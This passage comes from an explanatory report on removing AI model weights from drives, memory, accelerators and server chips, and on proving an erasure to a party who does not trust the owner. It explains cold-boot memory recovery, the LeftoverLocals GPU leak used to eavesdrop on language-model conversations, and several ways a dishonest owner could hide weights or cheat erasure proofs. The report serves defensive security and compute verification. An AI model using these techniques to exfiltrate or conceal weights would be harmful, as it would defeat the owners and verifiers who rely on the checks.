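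However, each hard erase uses up one of a drive's 4 to 16 slots. A four-slot drive that changed customers every six months would run out after two years. It could keep working in a permanent mode that uses a fixed value instead of the random number, but its owner could then erase only the soft epoch key.

The hardware block also reports whether the epoch keys still exist, and therefore whether the drive is in an erased state. Start-up code in read-only memory passes on the state of the fuses before the main firmware loads, so compromised firmware can't misreport it later. This gives an owner much better evidence than a message that the command completed.

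L.O.C.K. can also make a drive require keys from several parties. In the earlier hospital example, the developer could hold one of these keys and stop supplying it when the licence ends. Because the drive never stores that key permanently, the hospital group could no longer read the weights on that drive after the next power cut or restart. The group could still have copied them while the drive was unlocked.

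The design still requires some trust in the manufacturer, because ordinary firmware destroys the epoch keys and each manufacturer designs its own encryption circuit. OCP therefore expects every product to go through a security review. The design is also new. According to version 1.0, dated September 2025, the key block's firmware did not yet exist, and the summary of an October talk, Open Source Firmware Conference's *OCP L.O.C.K* (2025), still advertised an update on progress towards a 1.0 release. OCP lists Google and Microsoft as committed to using the design. The design would not change NSA's rules for secret drives.

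### How many blocks to read back

After an overwrite, an inspector can pick blocks at random and check that they contain only zeros. If a fraction f of the blocks still holds old data, a single random block misses it with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent picks all miss it is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one leftover block is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose 1 GB of weights is left on a 16 TB drive, so that f is 1/16,000. With 10,000 random blocks, the inspector finds it with a probability of about 0.46, slightly worse than a coin toss. For a 99% chance, (1 − f)^n has to fall to 0.01, which gives

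n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 1/16,000) ≈ 74,000.

At 4 KB per block, this means reading about 300 MB. An SSD can do that in seconds, but a hard disk has to move its head for each block, so it would take perhaps 15 minutes.

If all 10,000 sampled blocks contain zeros, the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 4.8 GB of data remains, which is enough to hold the whole 4 GB adapter. Sampling is no use for finding a 32-byte encryption key. The key takes up one block in 4 billion, so the inspector would have to read 99% of the drive for a 99% chance of finding it. With only one fast SSD to check, the inspector may as well read all of it, which takes just under an hour at 5 GB a second.

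The formula applies wherever the leftover data is among the blocks the inspector can read through the drive, as long as the inspector chooses blocks at random and the holder can't predict the choice. Each read request contains a block number, which the drive looks up in its map to return the current page. Stale pages and retired units have no number, so the inspector can never select them, however large n is. One of the San Diego drives still had about 1 GB of old data in its chips after 20 passes, but reading every numbered block would have shown only the latest pass.

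Reading back the drive also can't show whether a cryptographic erase destroyed every copy of the old key. The drive may decrypt the old contents with its new key and return noise. This shows that the drive has stopped using the old key, but a copy of that key could still be in the flash memory.

Checking the hidden flash requires taking drives apart, which an operator can afford to do with only a few. The same formula applies, with drives in place of blocks. If one drive in ten fails to erase properly, dismantling 22 at random gives a 90% chance of including a failure. Bugs tend to affect a particular model or firmware version, so the operator should sample each one separately.

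Encryption makes verification harder here too, because a laboratory that finds noise in the chips can't tell whether the key survives. Wei and colleagues describe a combined method called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases all the flash. A laboratory can then check that the flash is blank. If it is, a surviving key would have nothing to decrypt.

### Destroying or reusing the drives

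An owner who burns a drive no longer has to trust its firmware, and the cost may be acceptable for the weights of a frontier model. A cluster with 100 petabytes of flash would have 6,250 drives of 16 TB each. Replacing them all at an assumed $2,000 a drive would cost $12.5 million, well below the reported cost of training GPT-4. If the operator had kept its 700 TB of checkpoints on 44 dedicated drives, replacing only those would cost $88,000. This saving is a practical reason to follow RAND's advice to keep weights on a limited number of systems.

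Destruction still depends on people handling the drives correctly. A drive waiting for the shredder still contains all its data, and a technician can pick up the wrong one. Wiping drives before destroying them therefore makes sense even when the rules don't require it. OCP objects to destroying drives because it creates electronic waste, and most of these drives would otherwise have years of use left.

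A drive that held unclassified weights can reasonably be reused if the owner encrypted everything from the first write, destroys the key, runs the drive's sanitise command and reads the result back. A failed drive can't run that command, but if the owner encrypted the data in software and kept the key elsewhere, destroying the key still makes the weights unreadable. Otherwise, the owner should destroy the failed drive.

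## What stays in accelerators and servers after a model is unloaded?

A server that has had no power for an hour has almost certainly lost the weights in its ordinary memory. It has probably also lost the weights in its accelerators, though nobody seems to have published a measurement. Closing the program or restarting the server gives much weaker assurance that the weights are gone. Even after a month without power, a server holds data in chips outside its drives. Most of that data is settings and logs, but a few of the chips are big enough to hold an adapter.

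### From the drive to the processor

Suppose an operator loads the 500 GB version of the trillion-parameter model onto a server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The software reads the files from the drive into host memory, the server's ordinary working memory, and then copies them to the accelerators. Each H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as its processor, so it can hold an eighth of the model, about 63 GB.

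The weights then stay unchanged in HBM for as long as the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026). For every word of an answer, the processor reads them from HBM into small caches and scratch memories on the chip, which hold each piece very briefly. Host memory may also still contain a full copy, because operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs them again.

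| Copy | When the program exits | When the server restarts | When the power goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Host memory | May stay until other data replaces it | Much of it may survive | Fades within seconds, or more slowly if cold |
| HBM | Depends on the driver and the security mode | Depends on the driver and the security mode | Should fade like host memory, but without a published measurement |
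| On-chip memory | Stays until other work overwrites it | Unlikely to survive | Fades very quickly |

Data in host memory can also end up on the drive. When memory runs short, the operating system moves some of this data to a swap area on the drive, and when a program crashes, the system may save the program's memory to a file for debugging. Deleting only the model's files would leave both copies in place.

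Leftover weights in HBM would be fairly easy to interpret. Jain and colleagues note that the usual software stores weights in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer starts and how big it is. Their software scatters the weights to make this harder.

### How long memory chips keep data

Host memory and HBM are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes it, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can hold their charge much longer than that, and the charge leaks more slowly when the chip is cold.

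In 2008, Halderman and colleagues used a cold-boot attack to recover encryption keys from the memory of computers that had just been switched off. They cooled a memory chip to −50°C with a can of compressed air, and it kept 99.9% of its data for minutes, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). That is long enough to move the chip to another machine and read its data.

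If the remaining errors affected 0.1% of bits and were spread evenly, a 256-bit encryption key would survive with probability 0.999^256, or about 77%. A 16-bit weight would survive with probability 0.999^16, so about 1.6% of the weights would contain an error. Some errors would barely change a weight and others would make it far too large, but a thief could find many of the oversized weights and set them to zero. Text from secret documents would still be readable.

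An attacker can also leave the memory in place and restart the computer with a small program that reads it. *On recovering block cipher secret keys in the cold boot attack setting* (2022) notes that startup usually overwrites only small chunks of memory, and that an attacker may be able to bypass the memory check that destroys the contents on some machines.

Newer computers scramble data on its way to memory, but work cited in *Dataplant* (2019), a proposal for erasing memory inside the chip, shows that scrambling does not stop cold-boot attacks. A specification from the Trusted Computing Group has the computer reset memory at power-off, or at the next start if it did not shut down cleanly. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, still lists cold-boot attacks as a threat.

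The 99.9% figure comes from memory several generations older than today's, so it is a poor estimate for a current server. According to *Dataplant*, DRAM without cooling holds data for seconds at most. The rules for classified memory set much longer waiting times, 10 minutes in Australia and an hour at NSA.

There appears to be no public measurement of how long HBM keeps data after it loses power. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) studied a different fault, in which repeatedly accessing one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. The rate of these errors differed by up to 79% between sections of a single chip, so a measurement of data retention on one chip might not apply to another.

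An attacker can't unplug HBM and carry it to another machine, so they would have to restart the accelerator and read the memory before anything cleared it, or open the package. An owner can reasonably treat HBM as empty after the accelerator has been unpowered for an hour, but this assumes that HBM behaves like other DRAM.

### LeftoverLocals

Data can also pass between two programs on a machine that never loses power. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed a flaw that allows this in graphics processors (GPUs, the usual type of accelerator) from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. NVIDIA, which makes most data-centre accelerators, was not among the affected vendors.

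*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a flaw involving local memory, a small, fast region that a GPU uses for work in progress. On affected GPUs, one program could read what another had left there. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the flaw to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model. The attack worked even when the two users were in separate containers, the software partitions that operators use to keep customers apart.

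On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, Trail of Bits recovered about 5.5 MB of data each time the GPU ran a task. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this came to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports occasional errors in the reconstruction, such as "Facebook" where the model had named a different company.

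The main remedy was to install the vendors' updates, but SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via ‘LeftoverLocals’* reported that many devices were still unpatched when the flaw became public. Programmers could also make their GPU code clear local memory before it finished, but they then had to check that the compiler had not removed the clearing step as unnecessary while translating and optimising the code. TechRepublic adds that it may be difficult to confirm that an individual device has been fixed.

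Trail of Bits told SecurityWeek that the attacker's program has to be listening on the same machine while the victim's program runs. The attack therefore cannot work on an unplugged server. The demonstration recovered a model's answers but did not try to rebuild its weights. The attack matters most to an operator who runs secret and unclassified work side by side on one GPU and relies on software to separate them.

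### What confidential computing clears

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from whoever operates the machine. Both the protection and the clearing of data work differently in host memory and in HBM.

On the host server, the processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's confidential mode. Once the processor discards the key, any data left in the memory chips should be unreadable, much as after a cryptographic erase. Gu and colleagues caution that researchers have found a number of security flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions of this protection.

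The weights are encrypted as they move from host to accelerator, but HBM stores them unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow, as Jain and colleagues explain. Access controls keep other software from reaching them. However, NVIDIA says that in confidential mode its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which has its memory outside the processor package, encrypts data passing between the processor and the memory.

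On an H100, therefore, removing the weights while the power is on requires overwriting them. Gu and colleagues describe two ways the accelerator can do this in confidential mode. When software frees memory, the driver can send signed commands to a security processor inside the accelerator, which erases the freed pages. The security processor can also reset the accelerator, after which it deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anything outside can read it.

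Most of the evidence for this comes from NVIDIA. Its firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues pieced their account together from patents, the open-source parts of the driver and intercepted traffic. They could not determine which of two security processors sets up confidential mode, because NVIDIA's patents and a company talk identify different ones.

Gu and colleagues also found unprotected semaphores, the signals software uses to track when a command has finished, in the channel that carries the erase commands. In principle, a hostile operator who could alter one might make the driver continue before the memory was clear. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

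Attestation helps a little in verifying that an accelerator's memory has been wiped. An H100's attestation report contains 64 measurements, which are hashes of components such as its firmware and settings. Before releasing a key to the machine, a developer can check that these match NVIDIA's reference values, which shows that the accelerator is running genuine NVIDIA firmware. The report contains nothing about what the memory holds, so the developer still has to rely on NVIDIA's claim that this firmware wipes it.

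*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for Huawei's accelerators in which the accelerator decrypts the model only after cutting off the host's access to the relevant memory. This removes the need to trust the host's processor and operating system, but not the accelerator's manufacturer.

Jain and colleagues warn that someone who physically probes HBM could read the weights even in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to ruin the chip, and NVIDIA does not claim that its design stops it. If the operator has already unloaded the model, the attacker would also have to read the memory before it is wiped or loses power.

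Most servers that run models don't use confidential mode, according to Jain and colleagues, who say it increases latency by 10% to 20%. This may change, because NVIDIA promises nearly full speed on its Vera Rubin racks in *Confidential AI Solutions*. Without confidential mode, an owner who wants to clear the memory has to rely on the ordinary driver, overwrite the memory with other software, or cut the power.

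### Parts that keep data without power

Flash memory and similar chips keep their contents when the power is cut, and a server contains dozens of them. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, one of the servers Dell sells for AI work, has nearly 40 entries for such parts. The accelerator boards and the network contain more.

| Part | What it can keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller, a small computer for running the server remotely | Logs, settings, firmware | 8 GB of flash in the XE8545 |
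| RAID controller, which manages a group of drives | Data that was on its way to the drives when the power failed | 8 GB of backup flash in the XE8545 |
| Security chip (TPM) | Encryption keys | 128 bytes in the XE8545 |
| Firmware chips | Start-up code and settings | 32 MB for the XE8545's main start-up code |
| Network card | Its own firmware and settings | 8 MB for the XE8545's built-in network ports |
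| Data-processing unit, a network card with its own processors | Its operating system and perhaps logs | BlueField-3 |
| Accelerator board | Firmware and settings | A chip that records whether an H100 should start in confidential mode |
| Network switch | Its operating system, settings and logs | An SSD in some InfiniBand switches |

Owners may overlook data-processing units, accelerator-board management cards and network switches because they are not part of the basic server. Cisco offers NVIDIA's BlueField-3 data-processing unit as an option in the C880A M8, a current GPU server. A data-processing unit runs its own operating system, so an owner should assume that it has storage until the manufacturer says otherwise. Dell fits the accelerator board in its XE9680 AI server with a separate management card. NVIDIA publishes a procedure for wiping the SSD in its InfiniBand switches, which connect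 servers in a cluster. After the wipe, the owner has to reinstall the switch's software over the network.

None of these chips is likely to hold a whole large model. Passwords, network addresses and logs are more realistic worries, and on a secret network they may be secret themselves. But each of the two 8 GB chips in the XE8545 could hold the 4 GB adapter from the earlier example.

### Using a statement of volatility

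When equipment leaves a secure site, a security officer can use the manufacturer's statement of volatility as a checklist. Parts that lose their contents without power only need to be left unpowered for long enough. The officer decides whether each remaining part could contain the site's data, then clears it, removes it or records why it is harmless. Dell wrote in its guide to the M710, an older server, that owners should remove data from the hard disks by "locally approved methods" before taking the disks out of a secured environment.

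If a contractor removes the drives from an XE8545 before returning it to a leasing company, most of the remaining entries need little review. The voltage regulators hold factory-programmed operating parameters, and the chips on the riser cards hold information about the cards. An internal USB key needs more care because users can write anything to it, and so does a front-panel chip that keeps a copy of the system's event logs.

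In the statement's column for whether user programs or the operating system can write to a part during normal operation, the RAID controller's backup flash is marked "no", so an officer who checked only that column would miss it. Another column gives the flash's purpose, which is to hold cached data during a power loss. The controller's cache is 4 GB, so if the power failed while an engineer was saving an adapter, a large part of the adapter might have gone into the flash.

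Dell's statement for the XE8545 does not explain how to clear each part, but its statement for another server, the XR11, does. According to the XR11 statement, a user can delete logs and user data from one of the management controller's flash chips but cannot clear the chip completely. No utility can clear the chip that stores the start-up settings, and the server does not work without that chip.

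Manufacturers' statements also vary. Nutanix's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (2023), which covers servers built on Supermicro boards, lists the start-up flash as containing user data and erasable only with a chip programmer. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* for other boards lists it as containing no user data and erasable with software. Both may be correct because the boards differ, so an officer can't assume that one machine's statement applies to a similar machine.

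The XE8545 statement has no entry for accelerators, which is its biggest gap for anyone concerned about models. Dell leaves out parts that customers choose for themselves and documents some of them separately. NVIDIA (2025) has published a certificate of volatility for its Jetson Thor modules, which are small computers for robots and similar machines, but it seems not to have published one for its data-centre boards. A customer may be able to get one by asking. When a user called AManu5 requested a statement on Intel's support forum, Intel first asked why and explained that it usually gives this information to companies.

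NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) describes a service for DGX A100 systems that lets customers keep eligible faulty parts during a warranty return, because the parts may still hold sensitive data. A customer who can't determine whether such a part holds data can therefore destroy it instead of sending it back.

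## Can an owner prove a wipe to someone who does not trust it?

An owner can prove that a machine's memory was full of new data at a particular moment, which leaves no room for a model's weights. The proof works even if the owner is dishonest and controls every program on the machine. But the verifier has to know how much memory the machine really has and be sure that no other machine is helping it, and both are hard to establish in a data centre.

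In the earlier hospital example, the hospital group is the prover, because it holds the servers and claims to have erased the developer's weights. The developer is the verifier. A certificate of sanitisation would only repeat the group's own claim. A dishonest group could also defeat a random read-back over the network with a few lines of code that return zeros to every request while the weights stay on the drive.

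A proof of secure erasure (PoSE) avoids this problem by using data that the prover can't return unless it has stored it.

### Filling the memory with random data

Perito and Tsudik published the first protocol of this kind in 2010. They wanted to install new software on small networked devices that might already carry malware, so they could not trust anything running on the device. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), describe how it works:

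1. The verifier sends the device a stream of fresh random bits as long as the device's whole memory.
2. The device computes a keyed hash of the stream, which is a hash that also depends on a second value, the key. The last bits of the stream serve as the key.
3. The device returns the hash, and the verifier compares it with its own result.

Because the key arrives last, the device can't hash the stream as it comes in and discard each piece. It has to store everything until the end, and random bits can't be compressed. A server holding 16 TB of random bits in 16 TB of storage has no space for anything else, whatever software it runs.

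Perito and Tsudik argued for the protocol's security only informally, and they did not say which properties the keyed hash needs. The protocol also requires a lot of network traffic. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which describes tests on AI hardware, puts the memory and storage of a rack of servers at 500 TB. Sending that much random data over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours.

A more serious weakness is that another machine could help the device cheat. If the device forwards the stream to a laptop in the next room, the laptop can store the bits and compute the hash while the device's memory stays unchanged. Most later protocols therefore assumed that the device was completely isolated during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this means jamming its radio or putting it in a Faraday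 cage, a metal enclosure that blocks signals. For a server, it would mean unplugging every cable except the power and the verifier's link.

These protocols also have a different aim from the sanitisation rules described earlier. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish them from permanent erasure, which has to withstand analysis in a forensic laboratory. Removing malware only requires that the device itself can no longer use the old data, so a solid-state drive could pass the test while its chips still held stale pages of the weights. A PoSE addresses the developer's worry that the hospital group is lying, but the developer needs sanitisation if it is worried about a thief who later buys the hospital's old drives.

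### Computing the fill on the device

In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs found a way to avoid the long transmission. The verifier sends only a short random number, and the device uses it to compute enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few pieces of that data and expects them quickly. A dishonest device might store only the short number and recompute each piece on request, so the pieces have to be slow to recompute.

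The usual way to achieve this starts from a graph, which here means a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents. Every node n gets a label L(n), which the device computes with a hash function H:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)),

where p₁ to pₖ are the node's parents. A node without parents gets L(n) = H(n). The verifier's random number determines H, so the device can't prepare the labels in advance.

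Suppose node 1 has no parents, node 2 has node 1 as its parent, and node 3 has both of them. Then

L(1) = H(1), L(2) = H(2, L(1)), L(3) = H(3, L(1), L(2)).

The device needs L(1) to compute L(2), and both to compute L(3). Cheating is still easy in a graph this small, because a device that deletes L(3) can recompute it from the other two with a single hash. A useful graph needs enough connections that, whichever labels the device keeps, most of the missing ones take a long chain of hashes to rebuild.

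The work in Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs's protocol grows with the square of the memory, which is tolerable for a device with a few kilobytes but infeasible for a server. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. If the work were exactly the square of that number of hashes, a processor that computed 40 million hashes a second would need about 15,000 years.

In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias reduced the work so that it grows only slightly faster than the memory. However, they could prove only that the device had erased 1/32 of its memory. For an H100 accelerator with 80 GB, that would leave 77.5 GB unaccounted for, more than enough for its 63 GB share of the quantised trillion-parameter model. They also proposed a second protocol, based on hash functions that are hard to invert, but its proof assumes that a cheating device cannot compute hashes while answering challenges. Gil-Pons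 and colleagues know of no way to enforce that.

### Replacing isolation with a deadline

Bursuc and colleagues dropped the requirement that the device be isolated. They assume instead that any outside helper is too far away to answer in time, which the verifier enforces by timing every reply. Engineers already use this technique, known as distance bounding, to stop thieves from relaying the signals of contactless payment cards. Trujillo-Rasua had applied it to memory erasure in 2019, but Bursuc and colleagues found an attack that his analysis had missed. As the test in his scheme went on, some of the stored data was no longer needed for any later challenge, so a cheating device could discard it.

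In their own protocols, the device first fills its memory. The verifier then sends a series of challenges, each for the contents of one randomly chosen location, and times each reply. It accepts the proof only if every reply is correct and on time. The helper can have unlimited memory and computing power and can load anything onto the device before each challenge, but it can't act between a challenge and the reply.

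They give three protocols. The simplest fills the memory with random data from the verifier, much as Perito and Tsudik did, and its security does not depend on any assumption about hash functions. The other two compute the fill from a graph, and they are secure only if

q < γ.

Here q is the most hashes the device can compute before the deadline for a reply, and γ (gamma) is the fewest it needs to rebuild a label that it should have stored but didn't. If q is 1,000 and γ is 1,024, the device can't rebuild a missing label in time to hide that it didn't store it.

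The graph has to guarantee γ no matter which labels a cheating device keeps. Suppose the verifier can ask for any of μ labels. Bursuc and colleagues call a graph depth-robust if, whichever s labels from the graph the device has stored, at least μ − s of those μ labels lie at the end of a path of γ or more nodes whose labels are missing. Earlier work usually guaranteed only one such path, which a single random question would almost certainly miss.

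The device also has to build the labels in little more space than the finished labels occupy, since the program can't fill memory it needs for its own computation. Bursuc and colleagues designed a new family of graphs with both properties.

If the device holds back a fraction f of its memory, its chance of passing r challenges is at most about (1 − f)^r, by the same sampling arithmetic as for reading back a wiped drive. A device that keeps 6 KB of malware in 100 KB of memory has room for only 94% of the labels, so its chance of passing 112 challenges is about 0.1%.

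For a 4 GB adapter hidden in an H100's 80 GB, f is 0.05 and 135 challenges give the same assurance. If the adapter is hidden in 15 TB of storage, f is much smaller and the verifier needs about 26,000 challenges. At a millisecond each, these would take less than half a minute.

### Seven protocols on three small chips

Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven of the protocols on three microcontrollers, the small processors used in household and industrial devices. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The table shows the total time on two of the chips, using the fastest hash function for each. The CC2652 is faster and, unlike the F5529, has built-in circuits for hashing.

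| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Resists outside help | 2 KB on the F5529 | 8 KB on the CC2652 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Karame and Li, a variant of Perito and Tsudik | All, without a formal proof | No | 2.9 s | 23.3 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | All | No | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
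| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was best everywhere. The methods that send random data did well on the F5529, which used a simple Bluetooth module, and badly on the CC2652, whose newer version of Bluetooth requires more processing per message. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs's protocol was among the fastest on the CC2652, even though its computation grows with the square of the memory size. At 8 KB, it had only just begun to fall behind Karvelas and Kiayias's protocol.

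The 90% figure comes from using 71 timed challenges, which leaves a cheat a 0.1% chance of passing. Proving that a device had erased 99% would take hundreds of challenges, which Gil-Pons and colleagues considered too slow over Bluetooth.

These results are a weak guide to servers. The 130 GiB in the earlier calculation is about 17 million times the 8 KB on the CC2652, and data-centre networks are far faster than Bluetooth. However, the choice that mattered most on the microcontrollers, whether to send the fill or compute it, also applies to AI hardware.

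### Tests on AI hardware

Amodo Design, an engineering company, tried Bursuc and colleagues' graph method on a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The company is interested in checking what a data centre has been computing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also lists memory wiping as a supporting measure for such checks.

Amodo first built the software for a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. An ordinary program can't fill a computer's memory, because the operating system decides which physical memory each program gets and moves data to disk when space runs short. So Amodo built the eraser into the core of a stripped-down Linux system, which the Pi loaded over the network. The machine crashed when the eraser overwrote memory the system needed. The working version erased more than 1,900 MB of the Pi's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state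 drive.

A server takes much more work. For 130 GiB of memory, the eraser has to store about 4.4 billion labels, but it has to compute 9.1 trillion hashes to get them. Most of the hashes produce what Amodo calls scaffolding, the intermediate labels that the eraser discards because a cheat could recompute them too easily. Amodo's server processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so the job would take

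9.1 trillion ÷ 40.9 million ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or a little over 61 hours.

Amodo's first published estimates were wrong because, by its own account, it had left out part of the requirement to store only robust labels, which take at least γ hashes to rebuild. Without that requirement, a cheat could discard labels that are easy to rebuild and still answer on time. The figures here come from the corrected version.

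To save time, Amodo split the memory into chunks and computed a separate graph for each. The chunks can be small as long as γ stays above q. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which gives

q = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

γ is always a power of two in these graphs, so Amodo chose the next one up, 65,536. Each graph then has 65,536 robust labels of 32 bytes each, which fill a 2 MiB chunk.

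Chunking helps because smaller graphs need fewer hashes per label. By Bursuc and colleagues' formula, a graph with 2^k stored labels needs about 2(k² + k + 3) hashes per label. With k = 32, which roughly fits the 130 GiB, that is 2,118, close to Amodo's figure of 2,084. With k = 16, for a 2 MiB chunk, it is 550. Chunking alone would therefore cut the 61 hours to about 16. The rest of the saving comes from processing many chunks at once.

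Amodo's estimate with chunks for a GB200 compute tray, a server in an NVIDIA rack, was 43 minutes without the disks and more than 24 hours with them.

| Figure | How Amodo got it |
|---|---|
| 40.9 million hashes a second | Measured on the server's processor |
| 160 MiB a second, or about 95 minutes for 1 TB | Measured on one solid-state drive |
| 61 hours for 130 GiB in a single graph | Calculated from the hash rate |
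| 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| More than 24 hours with 15 TB of disk | Scaled up from the one drive |

Both headline estimates are therefore extrapolations to a machine that Amodo did not test, and the 24-hour figure is the less reliable of the two. The tested drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second, probably because its fast cache was full. Server drives that sustain 2 GB a second would write 15 TB in just over two hours, if the processors could compute labels that quickly. If they can't, Amodo suggests using the accelerators to compute the labels.

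The safety margin is also small, since γ is only 1.6 times q. An owner who secretly installed a processor that hashed twice as fast could rebuild missing labels before the deadline. The verifier could shorten the deadline to prevent this. Amodo considers a millisecond generous, because reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data-centre switches add only microseconds. A deadline of 100 microseconds would reduce q to 4,090, making γ 16 times q.

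Bursuc and colleagues' proof also assumes an ideal hash function, whose outputs nobody can predict without computing them. Amodo used a faster construction on the server's main processor, which is based on the AES cipher and isn't a cryptographic hash. Amodo argues that this construction is good enough for the purpose, and it may be, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The proof is also weaker against a cheat who can make lucky guesses about labels. With Amodo's numbers, the bound for such a cheat helps only when the cheat stores less than about 82% of the fill, which leaves about 24 of the 130 GiB outside the strict guarantee. Nobody has shown how to exploit this gap, and Bursuc and colleagues list narrowing it as future work, but a developer cannot yet get a mathematical guarantee about a 4 GB adapter.

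### Where a dishonest owner could hide the weights

Some memory has to survive the wipe, because the machine needs a working operating system, drivers and the eraser itself. Amodo expects to get this below 1 GiB on a server. That is far too small for a large model, but the 4 GB adapter would just fit if the owner quantised it from 16 bits to 4. A 32-byte key to an encrypted copy stored elsewhere would fit easily. The verifier can limit the risk by supplying the operating system, as Amodo did by loading the Pi's over the network, but would still have to make sure that the machine was running only that system.

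The spare flash in solid-state drives is a bigger problem. An owner who rewrote a drive's firmware could keep data there during the test. In an online discussion of Amodo's results, one commentator multiplied Amodo's estimates of unwipeable memory across all the devices in a rack and concluded that, because of this spare flash, a full wipe would leave more than 100 TB untouched.

Amodo's 1 GiB limit doesn't contradict this, because it covers the software that has to keep running, not the spare flash. At the San Diego team's 6% to 25%, Amodo's 500 TB for a rack would come with 30 to 125 TB of spare flash. But Amodo's 24-hour estimate assumes 15 TB of disk per system. If that means per tray, a standard rack of 18 trays has 270 TB of disk and only 16 to 68 TB of spare flash. So 100 TB is possible but on the high side, and it is calculated from capacities, not measured. Even 16 TB would hold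 32 copies of the quantised trillion-parameter model.

An owner with several machines could also move the data around during the test. If the hospital group wiped its servers one at a time, it could send the weights from the second server to the first as soon as the first had passed. Moving the 500 GB model over a 400-gigabit link would take ten seconds. Amodo proposes filling all the memory and disks at once, then sending challenges to randomly chosen locations across them. This is manageable for one machine but harder for a rack, where the verifier may not be able to see what passes between the trays.

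All of this assumes the verifier knows about every device. Amodo notes that network switches also have memory, which it has not yet worked out how to wipe. The owner might also install a drive that is larger than labeled, or hide a whole server behind a wall.

A deadline of one millisecond does little against a hidden server nearby. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in that time, so a helper up to 100 km away could in theory receive a question and return the answer. Cutting the deadline to 10 microseconds would reduce the distance to 1 km, which would still include the rest of the building. Bursuc and colleagues assume that any helper is distant, which is reasonable for a sensor on a table next to the verifier's laptop, but in a data centre somebody has to trace the cables to rule out a nearby helper.

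### Whether a day is too long

How much the disks' slowness matters depends on why the verifier wants the wipe. When a licence ends, the hospital group has to do the wipe only once, and a day without the servers is a minor disruption. The developer also cares most about the disks, because the weights have been stored there for three years.

The oldest method, filling the disk with random data sent by the developer, may suit this case best. At the speed of Amodo's drive, this takes a connection of about 1.3 gigabits a second, which ordinary office equipment can provide. As long as the disk is the bottleneck, computing the fill on the server saves no time, and sending it removes the need to know how fast a cheater can hash. The developer would not have to store 15 TB of random data, because it could generate the stream from a secret seed and recompute the parts it wanted to check.

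Speed matters much more to people who want to wipe racks repeatedly to verify that a data centre is running approved models and not secretly training a new one. They would combine wipes with a limit on each rack's network connection. At 10 MB a second, for example, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day at one byte per parameter. If the verifier wiped the rack every day, the rack could never build up much of a new model. A 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of each day, whereas a 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work.

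Some people doubt that such wipes are worth the trouble, since a rack's contents may not matter if the verifier already checks everything that leaves it. Supporters regard wiping as a second line of defence, in case the checks miss something or the owner finds a hidden way to get data out.

One proposed solution is to keep disks out of the racks and have the trays reload approved weights from a separate storage bank after each wipe. This would bring the time back to Amodo's 43 minutes and remove the spare flash from the racks. Amodo lists the design of such data centres among its open questions. The storage bank would still need checking, because matching the hashes of the approved files does not check the free space around them, but the verifier could run the bank itself or give the racks read-only access.

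Another proposal would reuse the fast network that links racks during training. The verifier's servers would send random data over it and then request the data back. At an estimated 4 TB a second, filling the full 500 TB would take about two minutes, but the disks could not write that fast. Both proposals would therefore work best for racks without disks. That is a reasonable way to build a new data centre, but it would not help with the hospital's existing servers.

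### What the developer learns

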